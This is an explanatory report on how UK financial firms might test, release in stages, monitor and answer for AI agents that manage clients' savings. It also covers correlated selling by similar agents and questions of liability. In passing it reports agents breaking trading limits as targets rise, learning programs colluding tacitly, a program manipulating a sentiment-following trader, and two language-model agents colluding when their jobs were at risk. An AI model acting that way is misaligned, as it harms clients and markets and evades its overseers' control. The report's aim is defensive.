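The suitability profiles should include awkward clients, such as one who forgets to mention her rent arrears and one who changes her mind halfway through. For some of them, the right answer should be to do nothing or to refer the client to a person. Qualified advisers should write down an acceptable range for each client before they see what the agent proposes. The profiles should be as brief as real clients' messages, because a tidy 300-word description makes the test too easy for the agent.

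The firm should connect the agent to a practice account so testers can check what it did as well as what it wrote. Some tests need to cover weeks of simulated trading, because an agent that obeys its limits at first may break them once its target rises, as Ling and colleagues found.

Tests of equal treatment need many profiles, because an agent's answers vary anyway. Suppose a firm changes "I am a woman" to "I am a man" in 50 profiles, and the recommended share of stocks rises by 2 percentage points on average. If the effect typically varies by 10 points from one profile to another, the true average could be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 5. With the same result from 1,000 profiles, the range would be a rise of 1.4 to 2.6 points, so the firm would have a real difference to explain.

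Stress tests should include markets in which the assets investors usually turn to for safety also lose value. Global shares and UK government bonds both fell in 2022, so an agent that moved its clients from shares into bonds could have exposed them to further losses. Outage tests should include cases where the agent can't tell whether an order went through. If the connection drops after it orders £10,000 of a fund and it repeats the order, the client may end up with £20,000 of it.

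The staff who will be on duty should test the stop control, not just the engineers who built it. Knight Capital's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second on average, so a control that took one minute to work would have let through about 89,000 trades. The law firm CMS asks in *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* whether a firm can suspend an agent without disrupting its regulated services. A good way to find out is to switch the agent off in a full rehearsal and see whether clients can still check their balances, withdraw money and place their own orders.

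### Who sets the pass mark

The FCA has long said that it won't introduce rules specific to AI, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Each firm therefore has to choose its own pass mark for pre-launch tests. The team that built the agent shouldn't choose it, because they want to launch. A named executive should approve it before testing starts, with advice from risk and compliance staff whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. A firm that sets the pass mark after seeing its agent fail 2% of the time may well decide that 2% is acceptable.

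Ordinary code should make some failures impossible, such as a payment to an unapproved payee. If even one such failure occurs in testing, the code doesn't work, and the firm should not release the agent until the code is fixed. Unsuitable advice needs a different standard, since no adviser gets every case right. The firm could set a maximum error rate based on the likely harm. If an unsuitable action costs a client £300 on average, an agent that takes 200,000 actions a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong costs clients £300,000 a month. A firm unwilling to repay that much needs a limit below 0.5%.

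The firm should also limit how many times an agent can retake a test. An agent that fails 2% of cases has a 13% chance of getting through a 100-case test without a mistake. If the firm draws 100 new cases after each failed test, the agent has a 51% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing the same cases is worse, because developers can fix those particular answers and leave similar faults elsewhere, so the firm should keep some cases hidden from them.

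### Testing a targeted support service

Targeted support is a new regulated activity in the UK that falls between general guidance and personal advice. An authorised firm groups people with similar needs and makes a suggestion suited to each group, without a full suitability assessment. For example, it might suggest that people in their fifties with large cash savings consider a diversified fund.

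*Agentic AI for Scaling Targeted Support* (Cummins, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents could deliver this service. In its framework, developed at the University of Strathclyde, specialised agents work alongside the assistant that talks to clients. They manage the groups, watch for conversations that drift into personal advice, look for signs of vulnerability, keep the assistant's facts up to date and maintain an audit record. If a single agent did all of this, the firm would struggle to show that the compliance checks were independent of the answers.

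The framework is conceptual, so a firm that adopted it would still have to test it. Separate agents make testing easier because the firm can measure each one. Suppose 4% of 10,000 test conversations drift into personal advice, often because the client asks something like "What would you do in my place?" A monitor that catches 90% of these misses 40. If it also wrongly interrupts 3% of the other conversations, 288 clients lose help that the firm was allowed to give. The firm needs a limit for each type of error, and it should also test the whole system in case the monitor misses the same problems as the assistant.

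The groups need separate tests. Cummins and colleagues warn that very narrow groups can turn targeted support into individual advice. Broad groups will include people whom the suggestion would harm. For example, the saver whose daughter is buying a flat next spring belongs to the group with large cash savings but shouldn't put that money into shares. Before launch, advisers could examine a random sample from each group and count how many people the suggestion would harm.

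### Why back-tests mislead

A back-test runs a trading strategy on past prices to see how it would have done. It can be badly misleading for an AI agent, because the model's training data may cover the same period. If a tester tells the agent that it is February 2020 and the agent sells airline shares, that decision may come from training data about the pandemic. Instructing the model to ignore what happened next does not reliably fix this. Testers can disguise dates and company names, but a model might still identify a famous crash from its price pattern.

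The safest test uses prices from after the model's training ended, which usually means only a few months of data. Steward, the nine-agent trading system, ran at live prices that it could not have seen in training, but its test lasted just 102 trading days, far too short to measure skill. If an agent's true advantage over an index fund were 4 percentage points a year, which would be excellent, and its yearly results varied by about 8 points around that average, it would need roughly 15 years of live trading before a typical result was statistically significant, and its developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

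Choosing the best of many tested strategies also makes it look better than it is. For example, a firm might test 100 versions of an agent's instructions on the same five years of prices, when none has any real advantage over the index. If each version's yearly results vary by 8 points, its five-year average varies by about 3.6 points, and the luckiest of the 100 will typically seem to beat the index by about 9 points a year. Similar versions tend to make similar trades, which would shrink this gap but not eliminate it.

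A standard significance test passes about one worthless strategy in twenty, so if a firm tests 100 worthless versions, about five will pass. One simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of versions, which means the best of 100 must pass at 0.05%. This works only if the firm counts every version it tried, including those a developer quickly discarded. The firm should then run the chosen version once on data that nobody used to choose it.

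A firm shouldn't release or advertise an agent on the claim that it beats the market, because nobody can establish that in a few months. The firm can find out much sooner whether the agent keeps costs down, stays within its limits and gives suitable advice.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When an agent does pass them all, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that result is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three.

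| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate, in 200,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the agent could therefore still make 200 harmful mistakes a month. The true figure may be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't establish that. If one test fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the firm would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

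The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and they seldom are. A firm might write 30 client stories and produce 100 variants of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent always handles the variants of a story in the same way, the firm has in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%. If the results agree only partly, the effective number of tests is roughly n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the total number of tests, m is the number of variants per story and r measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With r at only 0.2, the 3,000 tests count as about 144 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to 2.1%, or about 4,200 failures a month.

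Correlated errors also change when harm occurs. An average of 200 failures a month could be spread evenly, giving supervisors time to notice, or it could come from two years without a problem followed by one outdated tax rule that harms 4,800 clients in a week.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases the firm tested. An agent that has passed 3,000 tests on employed homeowners might still fail often with self-employed tenants. Real clients will bring situations the testers didn't think of, which is the main reason to release an agent slowly.

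### A release in four stages

The numbers below would suit a firm that expects to serve 100,000 clients, with two actions a month for each.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Proposes actions for real requests, but the firm carries out none of them | Advisers compare 1,000 proposals a month with their own decisions |
| Approval of every action | Acts for 500 clients after a supervisor agrees | Supervisors check all 1,000 actions a month |
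| Small accounts | Acts alone for 5,000 clients, with up to £5,000 each | Supervisors review a random 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly actions, plus the riskiest 5% |
| Wider limits | Acts alone within each client's full mandate | Supervisors review the riskiest 5% and a random 2% of the rest |

To move up a stage, the agent should complete 3,000 checked actions with no serious failures and at most eight minor ones. A serious failure is one that breaks the client's mandate or could cost her more than, say, £1,000. The limit of eight is based on a target minor failure rate of 0.5%. An agent with that rate would average 15 minor failures in 3,000 actions and would have eight or fewer only about 4% of the time. An agent with a rate of 0.2% would stay within the limit about 85% of the time.

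These counts depend on supervisors noticing the failures. If they catch only 70% of the bad orders the firm plants in their queues, the limit should drop from eight to about five.

Moving an agent back a stage should require much less evidence than moving it up, because an unnecessary move back usually does less harm than letting a fault spread. Any serious failure, or four minor failures in a batch of 500 randomly chosen actions, should send the agent back at once. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2% would reach four failures by chance in about 2% of batches. If its failure rate rose to 1%, it would do so in about 73% of batches. The supervisor on duty should be able to move the agent back alone, but only the responsible executive should be able to approve moving it up.

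Losses in a small account can still do serious harm, because £5,000 may be all that a client has. The firm should choose people for whom the money is a small part of their savings, such as the saver with £200,000, for whom it would be 2.5%. Early volunteers are likely to be more confident with technology than later clients, so the agent's record may get worse as the service opens to more people.

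Moving up a stage can also change what the law requires. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA has noted that some agent products may need authorisation at launch and others may evolve into regulated products. A firm whose agent starts by explaining funds should check its regulatory permissions again before letting the agent recommend or buy them.

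One objection is that this process takes too long. Collecting 3,000 checked actions takes three months at each of the first three stages. If the firm then doubles the number of clients every quarter, it needs 21 months to reach all 100,000. When the agent first acts alone, 95,000 people can't use it. If each has £10,000 earning 1% that could earn 4%, together they would miss out on almost £2.4m a month.

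Some actions are easier to reverse than others, which is a good reason to treat them differently. Switching between two instant-access savings accounts is easy to reverse, so the firm could move the agent to the next stage for that task after a few weeks of clean results, while still approving every pension transfer. This is a weaker reason to skip stages, because a repeated fault in a full launch could harm all 100,000 clients before anyone had seen the agent handle real money.

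### When the supplier changes the model

Many firms don't control the models they depend on. DIGIT reports that in the UK regulators' survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Of the respondents, 34% said they had limited insight into external AI systems.

Evidence from every stage may no longer apply when the model changes, because 3,000 clean actions by the old version don't establish a reliable upper limit on the new one's failure rate. The firm should ask its supplier to keep the tested version running while the firm checks the replacement. It should also have a second model ready in case the supplier withdraws the old one early. CMS treats being able to switch models in this way as part of a firm's resilience, and advises against depending on a single platform.

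To avoid repeating everything by hand, the firm can replay 3,000 recorded cases on both versions, as Feng and colleagues did on a smaller scale with Steward, and have people review only those where the answers differ in a way that matters. If there are 60 of these, and advisers who don't know which version is which judge the new one worse in 40 and better in 20, the firm should keep the old version, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time.

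This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the firm should still run its hidden suitability cases and its tests of hostile input and the stop control. If the new version passes, the agent can restart one stage lower for a few weeks instead of returning to shadow running. If an update can't wait, such as a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using, the firm can install it and require a supervisor to approve every action until the tests are complete.

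### Monitoring after launch

Many firms have written AI policies but don't continuously monitor how their systems perform. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews. Since 80% of the same firms had deployed agents, at least about 30% must have had agents but no ongoing monitoring. Many of those agents write code or help with office work, which poses less danger to clients. The Bank of England survey covered firms' use of AI in general, so it doesn't show how closely firms watch the few agents that trade.

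The Consumer Duty already requires firms to monitor whether customers get good outcomes, as the FCA stressed in a July 2026 review. Smaller firms may use a short list of indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026).

A firm could learn quite a lot about an agent that manages savings from a few measures. It could track how many clients have money in shares that they will need within a year, how their fees compare with those of the cheapest similar funds, and how often they reverse the agent's actions. The firm should calculate each figure separately for vulnerable clients, because an average over 100,000 people can hide serious harm to 500 of them.

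### The FCA's testing schemes and examples

The FCA runs two schemes that help firms test AI. According to the FCA's *AI Sprint summary*, the Supercharged Sandbox gives firms that are still experimenting more computing power, datasets and mentors. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use AI in real markets. The FCA wants it to show how a system performs in practice, so that firms can identify risks early and adapt their controls. The FCA reports that uses in the scheme include financial advice and that its technical partner is Advai.

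Live testing of this kind would suit the small-accounts stage, but few firms can take part. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each, though it left room for more. Firms have to compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*, and some respondents to the FCA's proposal worried about the transparency of other companies' models. A firm can test how a supplier's model behaves in its own service, but those tests can't show what the supplier will change next. The FCA promised to publish an evaluation at the end of the roughly 12-month process. The evaluation would be most useful to firms outside the scheme if it included the failures.

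On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*, drawing on its supervisory work, its contact with the industry and the two testing schemes. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. A committee of MPs had called for practical guidance earlier in the year. LawFuel expects closer scrutiny of firms' AI and advises firms to compare each use with the examples and have their evidence ready.

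The FCA has since said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), published on 30 November. The FCA updated its page of examples the next day. Firms could test consumer control by asking 100 ordinary clients to lower a spending limit and then stop the agent, without help, and timing them. If 20 of them can't find the control, it gives those clients little protection, even if the code behind it works well.

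*BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (Rundle, 2026) argues that the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects. The FCA could answer part of that criticism by publishing a complete case from AI Live Testing, including the number of tests, the failures found and the firm's reasons for going ahead or holding back.

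## What happens when many portfolios are run by similar agents?

A firm can test its agent thoroughly and launch it slowly, and its clients can still lose money because other firms' agents react to the same news in the same way. Most safeguards for a single account are designed on the assumption that the rest of the market will behave normally. For example, a rule to sell shares after a loss works only if someone is willing to buy them.

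### How limits can fail together

Suppose agents run one million accounts of $20,000 each, all invested in shares. A false report of a bank failure appears, and every agent sells 10% of its client's shares. Each agent sells only $2,000 of shares, which is probably within the client's mandate. Together, the agents put $2 billion of sell orders into the market in two minutes.

How far the price falls depends on how many buyers there are and how other accounts respond to the decline. If each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the first wave causes a 2% fall. Some accounts sell automatically when their losses reach a limit. If each 1% fall triggers another $0.5 billion of sales, the first 2% leads to a further 1%, then 0.5%, and so on, for a total of 2% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4%. If each 1% fall triggers $0.8 billion of sales, the total is 2% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10%. At $1 billion or more, each round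 of selling triggers another at least as large, until new buyers arrive or the accounts run out of shares.

Every limit in this example works as its designer intended, yet some clients sell at a 10% loss because of a false report. A circuit breaker that stops an agent from trading but leaves the client's investments in place doesn't push the price down further. If every account used this kind of breaker, the price would drop by 2% and stop.

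Much simpler software has already contributed to a crash like this. On 6 May 2010, a large investor used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of futures on the main US share index. A joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator found that the algorithm set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. A similar sale by the same investor within the previous 12 months had taken more than five hours. Share indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and then mostly recovered. A five-second pause in futures trading was enough to steady prices.

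### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding means ignoring your own information to follow other traders. Researchers at the US Federal Reserve tested whether language models herd, using a laboratory game first played by human professionals. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to trade. The models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own clues, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents.

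This is good news about herding, but agents can sell together without herding. Each trader in the game has their own clue, while real agents often read the same headlines and prices, so they could all reach the same conclusion independently. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated a stock market in which models with different strategies, information and wealth placed orders. The models followed their assigned strategies, but similar prompts led to similar trades. Another experiment in the survey found that models copy analysts' ratings when these appear in their context. Even false information can make models sell together, as when three models in an earlier test sold everything because of one fake headline.

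Other simulations have produced bubbles. In TwinMarket, which had up to 1,000 AI investors, optimism spread from one to another until it became self-fulfilling. In StockAgent, changing the underlying model changed how the market behaved, so results from one model may not apply to another.

Laboratory markets differ from real ones in ways that could lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the risk of a crash. They usually lack the pension funds and professional dealers who might buy when agents sell, which could make crashes look more likely than they are. But researchers often give their agents different information or strategies, which could make the agents look more independent than those serving a million customers of the same app.

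None of the studies in the survey measures herding among agents in real trading, although a standard measure exists. It compares the proportion of a stock's traders who are buying it with the average across all stocks. If half of agents are usually buyers, but 80% of those trading a particular stock are buying it, the gap is 30 percentage points. The measure then subtracts the gap expected by chance.

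### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs can also learn to act together at other people's expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several programs had information about an asset's value, other investors traded for unrelated reasons, and a dealer set the price. The programs learned by trial and error which orders earned the most. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

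In a competitive market, informed traders place large orders, which push the price towards the asset's true value and use up most of the profit. The programs learned to place smaller orders instead, and all earned more than they would have by competing.

The programs did this in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned something like a threat. Each held back while the price looked normal, but traded aggressively after a price move that suggested a rival had stopped holding back. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs couldn't detect when a rival had done this, but they learned to be overcautious. A program might place a large order, lose money through bad luck and rarely try again, even though large orders would have paid off on average. Because all of the programs learned the same mistaken lesson, none of them competed away the others' profits.

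Collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, so other investors would find it harder to trade at a fair price. It would also be hard to prosecute, because competition law usually requires an agreement, and these programs colluded without one.

The result applies more directly to professional trading firms than to the saver's agent, because an agent with $20,000 can't move the price of a large fund and most language models don't retrain themselves after every trade. A brokerage that trained one agent on the results of a million accounts would be closer to the experiment. Language models can also collude without this kind of learning, as the two GPT-6 Astra coffee roasters did when their jobs were at risk.

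A trading program can also exploit similarities among other agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which one program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate a trader that followed the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

### Savings that move by themselves

Agents that move savings to the best rate would be very useful to people with money in low-interest accounts, but they could make banks less stable. A bank lends out much of its deposits for years at a time, so it depends on its customers not all withdrawing their money at once.

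Banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. For ordinary retail deposits, the rules typically assume that 5% to 10% will leave in that time. Suppose a bank has £10bn of these deposits and has prepared for £1bn to leave, but AI agents manage £2bn of them. If a rumour leads the agents to move that money elsewhere, the bank could lose twice its planned monthly outflow in an afternoon. It might then have to sell bonds at a loss, which would make the rumour more believable. Even without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023.

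The type of AI could make a large difference. The European Central Bank published a simulation of a similar problem, in which AI investors choose whether to withdraw from a fund. Those that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when economic conditions gave them no reason to. Language models never withdrew when conditions were strong, but their choices were unpredictable when conditions were middling. A bank usually won't know which type its customers use, so it would struggle to plan for either.

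Agents could also make some runs less likely. UK deposit insurance covers up to £120,000 per person at each authorised bank, so the saver with £200,000 in one bank has £80,000 at risk. If her agent splits the money between two banks in advance, all of it is insured and she has much less reason to join a run.

### Are ordinary investors too small to matter?

Arguably, none of this matters much while agents control so little money. More than $500 billion of US shares trade on a normal day, so $2 billion of sales spread over the day would be less than 0.4% of trading. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) found little evidence that anyone was using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Few UK consumers would let an assistant trade without asking them.

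Clients also differ, so a 30-year-old's agent might buy shares after a fall while a 64-year-old's agent sells them. A Bank of England paper acknowledges that more personalised strategies could reduce herding, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. But personalisation can do this only if agents use the personal details they have. Most of the models Ross and Lo tested relied heavily on just one, the client's stated risk tolerance.

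The argument from size is also much weaker outside the largest markets. Suppose 1% of the million accounts each hold $1,000 of shares in a small company, and about $5 million of those shares normally change hands each day. If the agents all sell at once, they put $10 million of shares on the market, equal to two days' normal trading. A single bank can be vulnerable in the same way. The sceptics are probably right about the main share indices for now, but not about small companies, obscure cryptocurrencies or single banks.

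### The Financial Stability Board's advice

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. In June 2026, it published a consultation draft with 12 non-binding "sound practices" for firms that use AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final guidance came out in October.

Under the draft, boards decide how much AI risk the firm will accept. They could ban some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. Boards should also receive regular information on how AI is performing, reconsider the firm's approach as the technology changes, and make sure they and their staff have the necessary skills.

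For agents, the draft suggests that firms:

- give each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs;
- require human approval, or two separate authorisations, for transactions above a certain value;
- restrict agents' direct access to payment systems;
- test how agents interact with other agents, both before and after launch;
- investigate supervisors who approve everything.

These steps would help protect individual clients, but the draft does little about correlated selling. It warns that common models, data and infrastructure could lead to herding and make a crisis worse. In response, it proposes that each firm track its own dependence on suppliers, plan how to replace them, and consider joint exercises. A firm could do all of this and still not know that its competitors' agents are about to sell the same fund.

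Several responses to the consultation made similar criticisms. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that firms have little incentive to manage harm that falls mostly on others, and that the FSB should treat similar strategies as a major risk in their own right. MSP Advisory pointed out that firms may also use similar AI to check their agents, so one blind spot could cause the controls to fail at every firm at once.

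All 12 practices are for firms, so the draft doesn't give national authorities a comparable list for agents. It is meant to encourage supervisors and firms to share information, and it suggests that they work with AI suppliers on better disclosures for the financial sector. The Financial Stability Board had already suggested in November 2024 that authorities look for ways to fill the gaps in their data on AI use in the financial system.

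### The Bank of England and the Treasury Committee

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation would let regulators oversee these suppliers directly.

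Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed to the Bank's surveys, its meetings with firms and its work on AI scenarios. She agreed that stress tests are valuable and said the scenarios would feed into the Bank's wider testing, but didn't promise a separate AI test. She also said the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on simulations of herding.

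The Bank was doing more than waiting, though most of what Breeden described was research and monitoring. The committee's complaint about suppliers was stronger, because the Treasury had not designated any in the regime's first year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" of the Treasury (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). A Treasury minister told the committee to expect the first decisions during 2026.

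The simulations are part of a project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains that researchers will compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, to find out how the models interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The comparison could show whether agents sell together when they read the same news, which the Federal Reserve's game was not designed to test. In June, the BIS described the project as ongoing and gave no results.

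In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said the simulations could also explore whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. She added that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. Reuters treated the speech as a sign of new AI-specific rules (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*), but Breeden said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

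### Remedies that need an authority

A single firm can do part of the work for each of the main remedies, but none of them is complete without an authority.

| Remedy | What one firm can do | What needs an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | Run its agents on several models | Check whether different firms' models behave alike |
| Random delays | Spread out its own clients' orders | Set a common rule, so that nobody gains by selling first |
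| Market-wide circuit breakers | Stop its own agents | Require every trading venue to pause together |
| Oversight of suppliers | Prepare for a supplier's failure | Inspect the supplier and set standards for it |
| Concentration reporting | Record which model placed each order | Combine the records from all firms |

Model diversity helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of treating a particular fake headline as real and selling. If one model runs all million accounts, there is a 10% chance that they all sell. If ten models run 100,000 accounts each and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least half of the accounts sell is only about 0.2%. But if the models have all learned to rely on the same news site, that chance is still 10%. AI Standards Lab warned the FSB that using different suppliers doesn't necessarily mean having different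 failures. Firms also shouldn't give clients worse portfolios just to make the portfolios different. A cheap, diversified fund may suit most clients, and the danger comes from many accounts selling it at the same moment.

If random delays spread the agents' $2 billion of sales over five hours, the flow falls from $1 billion a minute to less than $7 million. A brokerage that runs all one million accounts has a good reason to delay sales, because its own clients' sales drive the price down. A brokerage with only 10,000 accounts has almost no effect on the price, so if it waits while others sell, its clients get a worse price. The delay rule should apply to agents' automatic sales of long-term investments, but not to sales that a client decides to make herself or that an account must make to repay a loan.

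US stock markets already have market-wide circuit breakers, which pause trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day and close the market if it falls 20%. These would interrupt the 10% fall in the earlier example but not the 4% one. A badly designed pause can speed up selling. China abandoned its market-wide breaker within a week in January 2016, after investors apparently rushed to sell before it triggered. Agents could do the same, much faster. Banks have no good equivalent, because a bank that stops withdrawals tends to confirm its customers' fears.

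Supplier oversight would be less useful against correlated selling than against outages and faulty updates. The UK regime addresses failures and disruptions in the services that suppliers provide to regulated firms. If a million clients received advice to sell from a model that was working perfectly, that would not count as a failure. The regime also may not cover an assistant that a client connects to her brokerage account herself. To limit the effects of a faulty update, regulators could ask a supplier not to move every financial firm to a new model on the same day.

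Concentration reporting should probably come first, because it would show how much the other remedies are needed. Suppose two brokerages each run 200,000 accounts on the same model. Neither can see the other's records, but a regulator with both sets would know that the model might react the same way in 400,000 accounts at once. The regulator could then test the model with a fake headline to see in how many of those accounts it would sell.

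## Who answers for a loss?

When an agent's safeguards fail, the client bears the loss unless she can recover it from someone else. In the UK, her chances of doing so depend heavily on who was running the agent, because clients of authorised firms have far more protection than people who use their own software.

Suppose a 50-year-old client has £150,000 of her pension in a fund of company shares. She has told her AI agent that she won't need the money until she is 67 and doesn't want to sell when markets fall. Share prices drop one morning, and the agent sells the whole holding. By the time she notices, the price has risen 20%. Buying back the same holding would cost £180,000, so she has lost £30,000.

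### Can a firm blame its agent?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

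That decision doesn't bind British courts, but English lawyers have reached a similar view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group set up under a government-backed legal technology initiative, published a statement on liability for AI harms. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded an AI system has no legal personality, so it can't owe duties or be liable itself. A business can be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it adopted or authorised them, or presented them as its own. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement is non-binding guidance.

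An employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UKJT concludes that nobody can be liable for an AI system in this way, because the system has no legal personality. The client therefore has to show that the firm or one of its staff was at fault, or that the firm broke a contract or a rule.

The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October by the FCA and three other UK regulators, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. It states that an agent's autonomy does not diminish the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The regulators had said much the same in a paper earlier in the year, according to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. This position helps a client whose adviser runs the agent, but it is much less help to a client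 who connected the agent to her pension herself, because she may then be the one who deployed it.

Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, and there seems to be no published ruling or arbitration award on who pays when an AI agent loses a client's investments. The nearest precedent may be *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault at an exchange, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the reversal was a breach of contract. It looked at what the programmer knew to decide whether the seller had known of the buyers' mistake. This approach works for a program with fixed rules, but the developer of an AI agent may not have foreseen a particular trade.

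### The same loss under four arrangements

| Who runs the agent | Whom the client can claim from | Main rules | Ombudsman | Compensation scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised adviser that built it | The adviser | Suitability, contract, negligence | Yes | If the adviser fails |
| An authorised adviser that bought it | The adviser, and occasionally the supplier | The same | Yes, against the adviser | If the adviser fails |
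| The client, using a general-purpose assistant | The assistant's maker | Consumer contract law, perhaps negligence | Usually no | Usually no |
| The client, using her own agent through a broker | The broker, for its own failings | The broker's terms and the dealing rules | Only about the broker's conduct | Only for what a failed broker owes her |

The Financial Ombudsman Service decides clients' complaints against authorised firms for free. It can order a firm to pay more than £400,000, so this loss is well within its limit. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays clients when an authorised firm has failed and can't pay what it owes them. Its limit for investment claims was £85,000 in 2025. Neither covers losses from an ordinary fall in the market.

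A client whose adviser built the agent has a strong case. The adviser manages her pension, so every sale must suit her aims. The adviser would struggle to justify selling against her instructions, 17 years before she needs the money. She can sue for a loss caused by a breach of the suitability rules but not for a breach of the Consumer Duty alone, though the ombudsman can take that breach into account.

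Her claim against the adviser is just as strong if the agent came from a supplier. Albu reports that the FCA said in guidance published on 24 November 2026 that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they build an AI system or buy it. Suing the supplier would be harder because she has no contract with it, and English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. The UKJT thinks developers of task-specific AI may often owe a duty of care, so she would have a better chance against the maker of a specialised pension agent than against the company that trained the underlying model.

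Now suppose she let a general-purpose assistant operate her pension provider's website. She probably has a contract with its maker, and UK consumer law requires a trader to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. The maker can't exclude that duty, but it may be able to cap its liability at what she paid, if the cap is fair. If she pays £20 a month, the cap could be £240 for a year's subscription, against a £30,000 loss. Mills notes that consumer law may provide redress outside the regulatory perimeter, but that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found that how well consumer law works can depend on the context.

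The maker could also argue that it never meant the assistant to manage pensions. The UKJT considers developers of general-purpose models less exposed to liability when harm comes from unforeseeable uses. Financial use is easy to foresee, since about a quarter of UK adults trust these tools for financial advice. But the FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of such advice, and a prominent warning would make it harder for her to argue that she was entitled to rely on the assistant. Her case could be stronger if the maker needed a licence for what the assistant did and didn't have one.

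She is in the weakest position if she used her own agent through a broker, because the broker carried out a valid order. For some complex products it must check that she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, but it doesn't have to ask whether a sale fits her plans. She would have a claim if the broker accepted the order after she had revoked the agent's permission, or failed to apply a limit it had promised to enforce. She could get a little help from the FCA's guidance, under which firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. If she built the agent from free software, she may have nobody else to claim from.

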